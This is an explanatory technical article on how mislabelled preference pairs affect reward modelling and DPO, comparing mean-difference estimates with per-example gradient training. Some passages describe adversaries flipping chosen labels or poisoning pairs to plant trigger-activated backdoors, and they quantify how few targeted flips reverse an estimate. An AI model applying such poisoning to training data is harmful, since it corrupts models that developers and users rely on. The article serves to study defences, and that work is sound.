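# Averages and per-example gradients as defences against corrupted preference labels

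## Preference pairs, corrupted labels and two ways of learning from them

Companies train language models such as ChatGPT and Claude in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then to imitate good answers that people have written. In a further stage, it learns from comparisons in which somebody reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Developers rely heavily on this stage because comparing two answers is usually much easier than writing an ideal one. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

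Preference data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and its answer is labelled as preferred. Switching the label to the Zuma answer leaves the text unchanged, but a model trained on the pair then learns the opposite preference. Large datasets hold more than a hundred thousand pairs, and some of their labels are wrong.

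### Who supplies the labels, and how they go wrong

Much of the research on wrong labels uses Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was collected. Workers from the online platforms MTurk and Upwork chatted with a model and saw two candidate replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply or, when their task was to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. At first, about twenty workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers spot-checked the workers' writing but did not filter workers by the quality of their labels, and they left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the workers' intuition.

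OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers after a screening test, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The language model GPT-4 scored the responses in the UltraFeedback dataset, and people and language models shared the labelling for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

Some wrong labels are simple mistakes. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an HH-RLHF conversation in which a user calls board games a great idea for a date and asks for other recommendations. The preferred reply only discusses board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together.

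Other pairs have no clear winner. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for help with a running routine, where both replies only ask the user a question. Trained annotators in the Skywork project also struggled with ambiguous pairs. Yeh and colleagues also found pairs in which both replies were harmful, such as two sets of tips for a burglar. The interface had no "both are bad" button, so the worker had to choose more or less at random.

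Raters themselves are another source of bad labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, list fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise among the causes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of survey research as evidence that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. A few labels may also be wrong on purpose. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, mention malicious alteration of annotations alongside distraction, though the two require very different defences.

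### Four kinds of corruption

A label flip swaps the preferred and rejected responses without changing either text. How well a defence works depends on how the flips are distributed across the dataset.

Random flips reverse each pair's label with the same probability ε, the flip rate, regardless of what the pair contains. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, call such a dataset "ε-mislabeled". Experimenters like random flips because they are easy to make. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses a typical procedure, swapping each pair independently with a fixed probability between 0 and 30% and reusing the same random seed so that every competing method trains on the same corrupted data.

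Real mistakes probably cluster on hard pairs, so a second model lets the flip probability depend on the pair. In Im and Li's version, each response has a true quality score r\*, and the label is right with probability σ((r\*(better) − r\*(worse))/ω). The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and ω sets how erratic the labeller is. If the two scores are equal, the label is wrong half the time. If they differ by ω, it is wrong about 27% of the time, and if they differ by 3ω, about 5%. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) applies the same idea by using a trained scoring model to rate both responses, and pairs with similar ratings get more flips. Xu and colleagues estimate the flip probability from the length of the responses, how predictable their text is, and the gap between their scores.

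The distinction may not matter much for honest mistakes. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a 770-million-parameter model on labels from three simulated labellers. One erred uniformly at random, one erred more on close pairs, and one ranked responses by scores with Gaussian error added. At equal flip rates, the three did about the same harm, though none simulated deliberate corruption.

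An adversary who makes targeted flips can change only a limited share of the labels, say 1%, and chooses the pairs where flips do the most damage. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, that is 100 flips, which would have little effect if spread at random. But if only 150 pairs concern medical advice, the adversary can flip two thirds of the labels on that subject while the overall flip rate stays at 1%.

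In a poisoned pair, the adversary writes or alters the text as well as the label. This makes it possible to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger.

### How many labels in HH-RLHF are wrong

Researchers most often quote a figure of about 25%, sometimes as high as 30%. It comes from more than one source, and the methods behind it measure different things.

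Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models, which score responses numerically, on the same HH-RLHF labels in ten different random orders. For each pair, they averaged the ten score gaps between the preferred and the rejected response. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the response marked "rejected" higher, even though they had trained on the opposite label. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation set. Its labels matched the originals for only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, against 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. Because the reward models learned from the same labels they were used to check, a mistake that annotators make consistently would pass as correct.

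Flipping suspect labels seems to help. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a reward model had rejected. A model trained on the altered data beat its starting model in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. The reversal therefore probably corrected more labels than it corrupted, but the result doesn't show that all of the 25% were wrong.

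Yeh and colleagues checked the labels directly by having three members of their laboratory relabel 160 pairs, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. The relabellers could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". The majority judged the rejected response better in 25% of the pairs and both responses bad in another 25%. With so few pairs, sampling error alone means the first figure could be anywhere from roughly 18% to 32%. That figure may also understate the error rate, because it is a share of all pairs, including those where neither response was better. Among the pairs where the relabellers preferred one response, the original label was wrong at least a third of the time.

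Agreement rates give a third estimate of the error rate. Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 examples and found about 63% agreement, though they suspected the sample was poor. If researchers and workers make independent errors at the same rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − e)² + e² = 0.63, which gives e ≈ 0.25. The assumption is crude, but the result is close to the earlier estimates. The OpenAI contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which gives an error rate of about 16% by the same calculation.

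The upper end of the range is somewhat doubtful. Gao and colleagues put the noise in preference data in general at 20 to 40%, and their compilation lists 27.9 to about 30% for Anthropic's dataset. That figure is for labels supplied by AI systems, so it isn't evidence of human error.

Estimates from automatic detectors vary more widely. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF but only 3.58% of HelpSteer, another human-labelled dataset. Part of the gap may arise because they scored each response separately, which can make a mediocre reply that beat a worse one look mislabelled. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025), which uses a modified training loss as its detector, also reports significant noise in HH-RLHF.

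All these estimates count disagreements with some reference, but a disagreement is not always an error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators labelled each pair. The annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and more than three quarters of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an unclear prompt. For example, the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift can be answered in 356 words or 53, and readers differ on which they prefer. Similarly, of the pairs on which Yeh and colleagues' relabellers disagreed, 94% were due to subjective questions or to differing criteria and thresholds, and 2% to mislabelling.

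*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a label as one random draw from the preferences of a population. If 70% of people prefer response A, a randomly chosen annotator has a 30% chance of choosing B without anyone having made a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues would object that some answers don't reflect any opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

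A careful second annotator would probably disagree with about a quarter of HH-RLHF labels, though an unknown share of those disagreements would be matters of taste. This affects how to read experiments with artificial flips, because the flips are added to existing errors. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong and an experimenter flips 20% of all labels at random, some flips correct old errors, and the true share of wrong labels rises to 35%.

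### Averages and principal directions

A language model internally represents a prompt and its response as a long list of numbers, with 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta. The difference vector d of a preference pair is the representation of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Flipping the pair's label only changes d to −d.

Ordinary reward modelling already involves difference vectors. Liu and colleagues show that if a response's score is a weighted sum of the entries in its representation, fitting the scores to preference labels is equivalent to logistic regression on the difference vectors.

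The first family of methods reduces all the difference vectors to one or a few summary vectors. The mean difference is their average, (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n for n pairs. The principal direction is the unit vector v that maximizes the sum of the squared projections, (v·d₁)² + … + (v·dₙ)². The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix computation, finds it. For the three difference vectors (3, 0), (2, 1) and (1, −1), the mean difference is (2, 0) and the principal direction lies within five degrees of the horizontal axis.

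On clean data like this, the two summaries are nearly the same. Engineers use them to edit a model directly, adding a mean difference to its internal activations to strengthen a behaviour or deleting a principal direction to suppress one.

### Direct preference optimization

The second family uses every pair throughout training. Its standard member is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). Classical RLHF first fits a reward model, then trains the language model to produce high-reward responses while staying close to the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that in the ideal solution to this problem, the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the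 prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the language model can serve as its own reward model.

Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the response labelled as preferred and y⁻ for the one labelled as rejected. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the frozen starting model. The margin of the pair is

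m = β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ].

A positive m means that training has so far shifted the model towards the labelled winner, relative to the loser. The constant β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. The DPO loss is the average over all pairs of

−log σ(m),

which is small when m is large and positive. Training lowers it by moving the model's parameters against the gradient, and the gradient of a single pair's loss is

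−β σ(−m) [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ].

The symbol ∇ is the direction in parameter space along which a quantity grows fastest. The bracket gives a step that makes the labelled winner more probable and the labelled loser less probable. The factor σ(−m) is the per-example weight, which scales that step. Before training the two models are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has weight 1/2. The weights spread out later, so that a pair with m = 3, which the model already ranks as the label does, has a weight of about 0.05, while a pair with m = −3 has a weight of about 0.95.

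This weighting is sensible when labels are correct, because it concentrates training on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model's text degenerate. But if a label is wrong, the same rule gives the pair more weight the better the model has learned the correct answer. Suppose the model has learned from other pairs to favour correct answers, and the Ramaphosa pair has reached a margin of 3. Flipping its label changes the margin to −3, so the pair now pulls the model in the wrong direction with twenty times the weight it had when its label was right. In a mean difference, by contrast, each pair's share is fixed at 1/n, whatever its label.

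### Two measures of robustness

Statisticians have long had two measures of how well an estimate withstands bad data. One, the breakdown point, is the smallest share of the data that an adversary must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Replacing one of a hundred numbers can move their mean arbitrarily far, but moving their median that far requires replacing about half of them.

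The influence function measures how far an estimate moves, per unit of contamination, when a tiny share of the data shifts to some value z. For the mean, it equals z minus the mean, so a point twice as far from the mean moves the estimate twice as much. For the median, it levels off, so an outlier of a billion has no more effect than an outlier of a thousand. The same idea applies to trained models, where the influence of a preference pair is the change in the model's parameters or behaviour if that pair had slightly more weight in training.

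Both definitions allow the bad data to take any value. Poisoned pairs come fairly close to that, since whoever writes them can choose the text. A flip can only turn d into −d, so it cannot make an average arbitrarily large. For flips, it is more useful to define breakdown as the share of flipped labels at which the estimate points in no useful direction, or in the opposite direction.

An average could therefore do badly on the textbook measures and still work well on mislabelled pairs. DPO's weights could help or hurt, depending on which labels are wrong and how long training lasts. For each kind of corruption, we need to ask which of the two families it harms and why.

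## Why an average survives random flips and fails against chosen ones

Suppose that random flips strike each preference pair with probability ε. A pair with difference vector d then contributes d to the average with probability 1 − ε and −d with probability ε. Its expected contribution is

(1 − ε)d + ε(−d) = (1 − 2ε)d.

Random flips scale the expected difference for every pair by the same factor, so they scale the average by that factor too. If μ is the mean difference on clean labels and ε is the flip rate, the expected mean difference after random flips is (1 − 2ε)μ. Below a flip rate of 50%, this points in the same direction as μ but is shorter. It keeps 60% of its length at a flip rate of 20%, and 20% at a flip rate of 40%. At 50% it is zero because the labels carry no information, and above 50% its direction reverses.

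For many purposes the lost length doesn't matter. A classifier that only checks the sign of a new pair's projection onto the mean difference gives the same answers as before. An engineer who adds the vector to a model's activations can multiply it by a constant to restore the length.

ε also includes errors that were in the data before an experiment. If those errors are random, the mean difference would keep 30% of its clean length in the HH-RLHF data, where 35% of labels were wrong after artificial flips.

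### The cost in data

The formula gives an expectation, but in a finite sample of n pairs, the components of the difference vectors perpendicular to μ don't cancel exactly. They leave an error whose typical size falls as 1/√n. Random flips don't change that size, because reversing a vector doesn't change its length. But flips shorten the average's component along μ, so the same perpendicular error tilts the estimate further. Keeping the tilt at what it would be without flips takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is about 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%.

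Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *An Average Classification Algorithm*, prove a bound on the distance between the sample mean and the true mean. If no vector is longer than 1, this distance is very probably within a small multiple of 1/√n, whatever the labels are.

### Convex losses that fail under random flips

Many common classifiers lack this protection. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied convex losses that fall smoothly towards zero as the model favours the given label more strongly. One of these is the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), which is the same function as the DPO loss −log σ(m). For every such loss and every flip rate between 0 and 50%, they constructed four points that a linear model can classify perfectly. When the model is trained on labels flipped at that rate, it gets two of the four wrong,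 which is no better than guessing.

We can read their four points as difference vectors: (1, 0), (γ, 5γ), and two copies of (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. A linear model with weights w gives each vector d the score w·d and ranks the pair correctly if the score is positive. With weights (1, 0), the model ranks all four pairs correctly.

With the logistic loss, γ = 0.01 and 10% random flips, the expected loss on a pair is smallest at a score of log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, because a higher score would add more loss on the flipped copies than it removes on the correct ones. The long vector (1, 0) gets close to that score once the first weight is about 2.2. Its correct copies then have a per-example weight of about 0.1 and its flipped copies about 0.9. Since correct copies are nine times as common, the two pulls cancel. The short vectors then determine the second weight. At first (γ, 5γ)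 pulls it up with a strength of 5, while the two copies of (γ, −γ) pull it down with a combined strength of 2. The minimum lies at roughly w = (2.3, 18.8), where both copies of (γ, −γ) have a score of about −0.17 and the model ranks them wrongly.

The mean difference works on the same data. On clean labels it is ((1 + 3γ)/4, 3γ/4), and its inner product with (γ, −γ) is γ/4, which is positive. Random flips at a rate ε below 50% multiply that product by 1 − 2ε, so it stays positive.

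Long and Servedio also tested a larger version with 4,000 examples, 21 yes-or-no features and a 10% flip rate. A majority vote over the features would have classified every example correctly before the flips. LogitBoost, an algorithm based on the logistic loss, had an average training error of 30%.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to language models. *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023) traces the failure to the linear model rather than to the loss. In the example, a more flexible model could give all four vectors a score of 2.2 and rank them correctly. But such a model needs more data, and with too little it may learn the flipped labels.

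### The unhinged loss

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, found a convex loss that avoids the problem even with a linear model. Let y be the label, +1 or −1, and s the model's score. The support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·s), which is zero for any point the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. Their "unhinged" loss removes the floor at zero, leaving 1 − y·s.

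Its values for the two possible labels, 1 − s and 1 + s, always add up to 2. Under random flips the expected loss is therefore

(1 − ε)(1 − y·s) + ε(1 + y·s) = (1 − 2ε)(1 − y·s) + 2ε.

The flips rescale the loss and add a constant, and neither changes which model minimizes it. This holds for any symmetric loss, one whose values for the two labels add to a constant C. Among convex losses, only linear ones are symmetric. If ℓ(s) is the loss for one label, the loss for the other must be C − ℓ(s), and both can be convex only if ℓ has no curvature.

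A straight line has no lowest point, so a model could reduce the unhinged loss forever by inflating its scores. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) reports experiments in which this caused trouble, and proposes a loss that is symmetric only over part of its range. Van Rooyen and colleagues instead add a penalty on the length of the weights. For a linear model on difference vectors, the quantity to minimize is then

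1 − w·μ + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is −μ + λw, which is zero at w = μ/λ. The best model is thus the mean difference itself, up to its length. In ordinary classification, the same calculation gives the centroid classifier, which compares a new item with the average of the positive examples and the average of the negative ones.

The researchers trained both losses on 800 points from a version of Long and Servedio's example and averaged the results over 125 trials. At a flip rate of 40%, the hinge loss misclassified 42% of the test points and the unhinged loss misclassified none. At 49%, the unhinged loss also failed, misclassifying 34%, because 800 noisy labels are worth 32 clean ones at a flip rate of 40% but less than one at 49%.

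An average can also do worse when the labels are good. On one of four real datasets, the unhinged loss had 19% error on clean labels, compared with 5% for the hinge loss, and its error was not the lower of the two until the flip rate reached 20%. Long and Servedio give the likely reason, which is that a nearly linear loss falls as much when training enlarges an already positive margin as when it corrects a mistake.

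Penalising large weights offers a compromise between the two kinds of loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty on the squared length of the weight vector turns the support vector machine into the centroid classifier, and that classifiers trained with other smooth convex losses approach it as the penalty grows. The penalty keeps all scores near zero, where a smooth loss is nearly linear. With the logistic loss, every pair then has a per-example weight of about 1/2.

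Long and Servedio show that some restraints don't help, including a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values and early stopping. Their early-stopping result covers only algorithms that fully minimize the loss along one direction in each round, not training by small gradient steps.

### What the labels contribute to other losses

A mean is also present inside many losses that look quite different. Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, split a loss into a part that is the same for s and −s and a part that changes sign. For the logistic loss,

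log(1 + e^(−s)) = ½[log(1 + e^(−s)) + log(1 + e^s)] − s/2.

Flipping a label turns s into −s and leaves the bracket unchanged. For a linear model, s = w·d, so averaging over the dataset turns the last term into −w·μ/2. The labels therefore affect the total loss only through the mean difference μ. If two people label the same texts and get the same mean difference, logistic regression fits the same model to both sets of labels, even if the two people disagree on many pairs. The square loss (1 − s)² splits in the same way, but the hinge loss does not.

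Random flips therefore change the expected logistic loss only by shrinking μ to (1 − 2ε)μ. The best weights can still change direction, because the label-free part of the loss doesn't shrink and so counts for relatively more. In Long and Servedio's example, that shift is enough to rank half the vectors wrongly. With the square loss, the label-free part is a simple quadratic, so the best weights get shorter without changing direction. This agrees with *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011), which found that squared error tolerates flips if their rate is uniform.

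Patrini and colleagues conclude that every loss of this kind is approximately robust. For the logistic loss under random flips, they compare the model that is best on clean labels with the one that is best on noisy labels. The two models' expected losses on the noisy labels differ by at most 2Bε‖μ‖, where B is the maximum length of the weight vector. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a model can make many more errors with only a small increase in loss. In the example, the wrong scores of −0.17 add little to the loss but halve the accuracy.

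### Flip rates that differ between pairs

The derivation at the start assumes that every pair has the same flip rate, or at least that the rate is unrelated to the difference vectors. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, work out what happens when this assumption fails. If pair i has its own flip rate εᵢ, its expected contribution is (1 − 2εᵢ)dᵢ. The expected average is then weighted by the factors 1 − 2εᵢ, which can change its direction.

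Suppose half the pairs concern factual accuracy and have the difference vector (1, 0), while the other half concern politeness and have (0, 1). The clean mean is (0.5, 0.5), which gives both qualities equal weight. If annotators label every accuracy pair correctly but flip 40% of the politeness labels, the mean turns about 34 degrees to (0.5, 0.1). More data won't correct this, because the flips have changed the expected value. If they flip 60% of the politeness labels, the mean is (0.5, −0.1), which points towards rudeness even though only 30% of all labels are wrong.

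A method that learns from individual pairs can do better here. Menon and colleagues prove that if every flip rate is below one half, a sufficiently flexible learner still finds the correct classifier, given enough data, because most labels for each kind of pair are still right and the learner can treat each kind separately. Even a linear model can work if a perfect ranking exists. According to *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014), a symmetric loss tolerates uneven flips if some model in the class has zero loss on the clean data. The unhinged loss rarely meets that condition because it keeps falling below zero. The plain count of errors meets it but is hard to minimize directly.

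Some uneven errors are harmless to an average. Workers who tend to choose the first response on the screen make most of their mistakes when the better response comes second. If the display order is random, those mistakes are unrelated to the texts and act as random flips.

Errors that cluster on hard pairs are probably mild too, provided that two nearly equal responses differ little along μ. Such pairs contribute little to the average whether their labels are right or wrong.

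*Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) describes a weakness of averages that appears even with uniform flips. In its simulation, one group was nine times as common as the other, and 30% of the labels were flipped at random. Linear discriminant analysis, which works from group averages, never reached the best possible error rate of 7%, even with a great deal of data. The flips preserve its direction but shift the threshold between the groups, unless the groups are equally common. Preference pairs avoid this problem because comparing two responses needs no threshold, but it returns if someone uses the mean difference to label single responses as good or bad.

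### Flips that an adversary chooses

Flipping a pair changes the sum by −2d, so an adversary does the most damage by flipping the pairs with the largest projections onto μ.

In an example with 100 pairs, 20 have a projection of 3 and 80 have a projection of 0.5. The mean is (20 × 3 + 80 × 0.5)/100 = 1.0. The adversary may flip 20 labels.

| Labels flipped | Mean projection |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
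| 20 at random (expected value) | 0.6 |
| 20 with projection 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 20 with projection 3 | −0.2 |

Flipping the 20 largest differences changes the mean to (−60 + 40)/100 = −0.2, which has the wrong sign. Flipping only the 17 largest is enough to reverse it. If 20 pairs are flipped at random, the mean reverses only if more than 16 of them are among the 20 large ones. On average four are, and the chance of more than 16 is well below one in a billion. The breakdown point is 50% for random flips but only 17% for chosen ones.

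Switching to logistic regression doesn't help in this example. With a single weight w, the slope of the average logistic loss at w = 0 is −μ/2, where μ is the mean. Because the loss is convex, the best w has the same sign as μ, so the adversary reverses both signs with the same 17 flips.

If no difference vector is longer than R, flipping K of N pairs moves the mean by at most 2KR/N. The example reaches this limit, since 2 × 20 × 3/100 = 1.2 and the mean fell from 1.0 to −0.2. Reversing a mean of length ‖μ‖ therefore requires flipping at least a fraction ‖μ‖/(2R) of the labels. If the longest difference vectors are ten times as long as the mean, that minimum is 5%. The adversary may well need more, because flipping long vectors that point in unrelated directions moves the mean less than flipping ones that point the same way.

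The same limit holds for poisoned pairs if their difference vectors also stay within R. In *An Average Classification Algorithm*, van Rooyen and colleagues show that when no vector is longer than 1, replacing a share σ of the data with anything moves the mean by at most 2σ. If 2σ is smaller than the mean classifier's margin on its correct answers, the error rate doesn't change.

An average without a cap on vector length has no such protection. In the 100-pair example, adding one poisoned pair with a projection of −101 makes the sum negative and reverses the mean. Shortening every vector to at most a fixed length, as some robust mean estimators do, restores the protection. In the extreme case, each pair counts only as +1 or −1. The 100 pairs then give a mean of 0.6 after any 20 flips, and an adversary must flip more than half the labels to reverse it. But the 80 pairs with small projections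 now count as much as the 20 clear ones, so if annotators make most of their honest mistakes on close calls, those mistakes do more damage than before.

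## DPO trained briefly on randomly flipped labels

DPO also begins by averaging, because every pair starts with the same weight of 1/2. Write g for the bracket in the DPO gradient, ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x). This is a difference vector like d, but in the space of the model's parameters. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the first step moves the parameters by

(ηβ/2) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n.

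A label flip turns g into −g, so random flips shorten the expected first step without turning it, as they do any mean difference.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works through a simple case in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features of each response. In that case, the first training step over the whole dataset is the mean difference of those features times a constant.

In practice each step averages over a batch of perhaps 64 or 100 pairs, and the weights soon begin to change. For a small margin m, the weight is roughly 1/2 − m/4, so at a margin of 0.2 a correct pair has a weight of 0.45 and its flipped copy 0.55. How soon the margin gets that large depends on β. With β = 0.1, it reaches 0.2 once training has multiplied the odds of the winner over the loser by e², or about 7. With β = 0.01, the factor is e²⁰, or about 500 million. That is less extreme than it sounds,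 because a response's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so small changes to each one multiply.

Early margins therefore carry little information about which labels are wrong. This is why *PLC-DPO*, which uses margins to correct labels, begins with a period of ordinary DPO.

### Five pairs that share one direction

Suppose four correctly labelled pairs have the same vector g, and a fifth pair, whose label is flipped, has −g. If the model can move only along g, the four correct pairs have a margin s and the flipped one has −s. Training raises s as long as the four correct pairs together outweigh the flipped one.

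| s | Combined weight of the four correct pairs | Weight of the flipped pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

s stops growing at log 4 ≈ 1.39, where σ(s) = 0.8. Each correct pair then has a weight of 0.2 and the flipped pair has a weight of 0.8, so the gradient from the one wrong label cancels the gradients from the four right ones. The model still ranks all five pairs correctly, including the mislabelled one. The wrong label only limits the model's confidence, which settles at 80%, the share of correct labels. With five correct labels, s would keep growing.

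*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports a similar result for the language models GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, trained on conflicting preferences. Margins rose for pairs that expressed the majority's preference but stayed negative and kept falling for pairs that expressed the minority's.

A large weight doesn't prove that a label is wrong. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) points out that a correctly labelled pair also gets a large update if it is hard for the model.

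The outcome changes if the model has enough capacity to treat the flipped pair separately. Let the four correct pairs be (1, 0) and the flipped one (−1, 1), where the second number is the value of a feature that only the flipped pair has. The first step points along (3, 1), which lowers the flipped pair's margin. As the correct pairs' weights in the gradient shrink, the flipped pair has more influence, and training raises the model's weight on the second feature. With small steps, the flipped pair's margin falls to about −0.35, then rises and eventually becomes positive.

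The model now fits all five labels, so further training can push the loss towards zero. It still ranks new pairs like (1, 0) correctly. But with its label corrected, the flipped pair is (1, −1), and the model ranks it and any new pair like it wrongly. The mean difference, (3, 1)/5, ranks the corrected pair correctly, and its weights don't change with further training.

### Im and Li's theorem

Im and Li prove that brief training can tolerate flip rates close to 50% if the data is plentiful and the two kinds of prompt are easy to tell apart. In their setting, each prompt has two possible one-token answers, and the kind of prompt determines which is right. The model represents a prompt as a vector of length 1, and training changes only the output layer.

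The vectors form two clusters, one for each right answer, around the directions μ₊ and μ₋. Within a cluster they follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere, and γ measures how tightly they cluster. As a check, Im and Li measured vectors from Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors' lengths averaged 139.6 and varied by less than 1%, and their average cosine similarity with the mean of their own cluster was 0.96.

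For N pairs and vectors with d entries, the theorem states that with high probability the error rate on new pairs is at most

c·exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ)))

for some constant c, as long as ε is below 1/2 by at least a constant times ((2 + γ)/γ)·√(log N/N). With d = 4,096 and γ = 1, the exponent is about −273, so the bound is practically zero. More data moves the permitted flip rate closer to 50%. For looser clusters, N must grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), which contains the same factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² as the data cost of a mean difference.

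The expected error is 50% at ε = 1/2 and rises roughly linearly with ε near that point, because reversing every label reverses every prediction.

The proof first shows that flips barely change the direction of the difference between the two cluster means, then that short training barely turns the model away from the direction of its first step. The result also holds for IPO and SLiC, two relatives of DPO that replace the logistic loss with (m − 1/2)² and max(0, 1 − m), respectively. With SLiC, every pair has the same weight until a margin reaches 1, so training follows the average exactly up to that point.

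The theorem's formal conditions limit training time so tightly that, with the DPO loss, no margin can exceed about 0.01 and every weight stays within 0.003 of one half. The theorem is therefore almost entirely about the mean difference.

The theorem's other conditions are just as strict. They require cos φ < 1/5 and tan φ ≤ √(log N), where 2φ is the angle between the cluster directions. The first condition means the clusters are at least 157 degrees apart, and the two together require N to exceed e²⁴, or about 26 billion pairs. The theorem therefore explains the shape of the error curve but guarantees nothing for datasets of ordinary size.

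Im and Li also suggest that the result covers unequal flip rates if ε is the average rate. This is doubtful when the rate depends on the text, because such flips can change the direction of the mean difference.

### Experiments with short training

The experiments are more informative about ordinary datasets. Im and Li first simulated clusters with d = 512, using γ from 1/8 to 2, datasets of 200 to 2,000 points and flip rates from 0 to 50%. They trained a linear model for ten epochs, or passes through the data, with each of the three losses. They averaged each configuration's accuracy on 2,000 test points over 100 runs.

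With tight clusters, accuracy stayed close to its level with clean labels at moderate flip rates and dropped steeply only near 50%. With loose clusters or few points, it began to fall at much lower flip rates.

A calculation for a plain mean difference shows why separation matters so much. Suppose each of 2,000 difference vectors is a fixed vector of length L plus normal noise with standard deviation 1 in each of 512 entries. The mean difference then ranks a new pair correctly with a probability of about

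Φ( (1 − 2ε)L² / √((1 − 2ε)²L² + 512/2000) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution.

| Flip rate | Accuracy, L = 4 | Accuracy, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 81% |
| 20% | 100% | 78% |
| 40% | 100% | 64% |
| 45% | 99% | 58% |

When L = 4, the estimate can lose most of its signal before it starts to misrank pairs, but when L = 1, many pairs start close to the boundary, so any further tilt lowers accuracy.

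Im and Li then trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's datasets for evaluating model behaviour, which cover "desire to remove safety precautions" and "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between agents that cannot communicate). They trained for two epochs with β = 0.1 at flip rates from 0 to 50%, in steps of 5 points, and averaged ten runs at each rate.

They measured separation as the distance between the mean representations of the two groups of prompts, and repeated the experiment with a smaller model and an instruction-tuned one.

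| Model | Separation, safety precautions | Separation, acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

All three losses showed the same pattern. Accuracy on acausal trades held until a higher flip rate and then fell steeply towards 50%, while accuracy on safety precautions began to decline much earlier and almost linearly. The instruction-tuned model was the most robust on both behaviours and the 3B model the least, though beyond some level extra separation helped little. Results were similar when uncertain cases were flipped more often.

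These models are well outside the theorem's conditions. If the distances are on the same scale as the average length of 139.6, the two groups' means in Llama-3.1-8B are only about 2 degrees apart for safety precautions and 8 for acausal trades, not 157. The task is also unusually simple, with short answers about a single behaviour. General preference data mixes many qualities, and some may be poorly separated even when others are not.

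### Longer training

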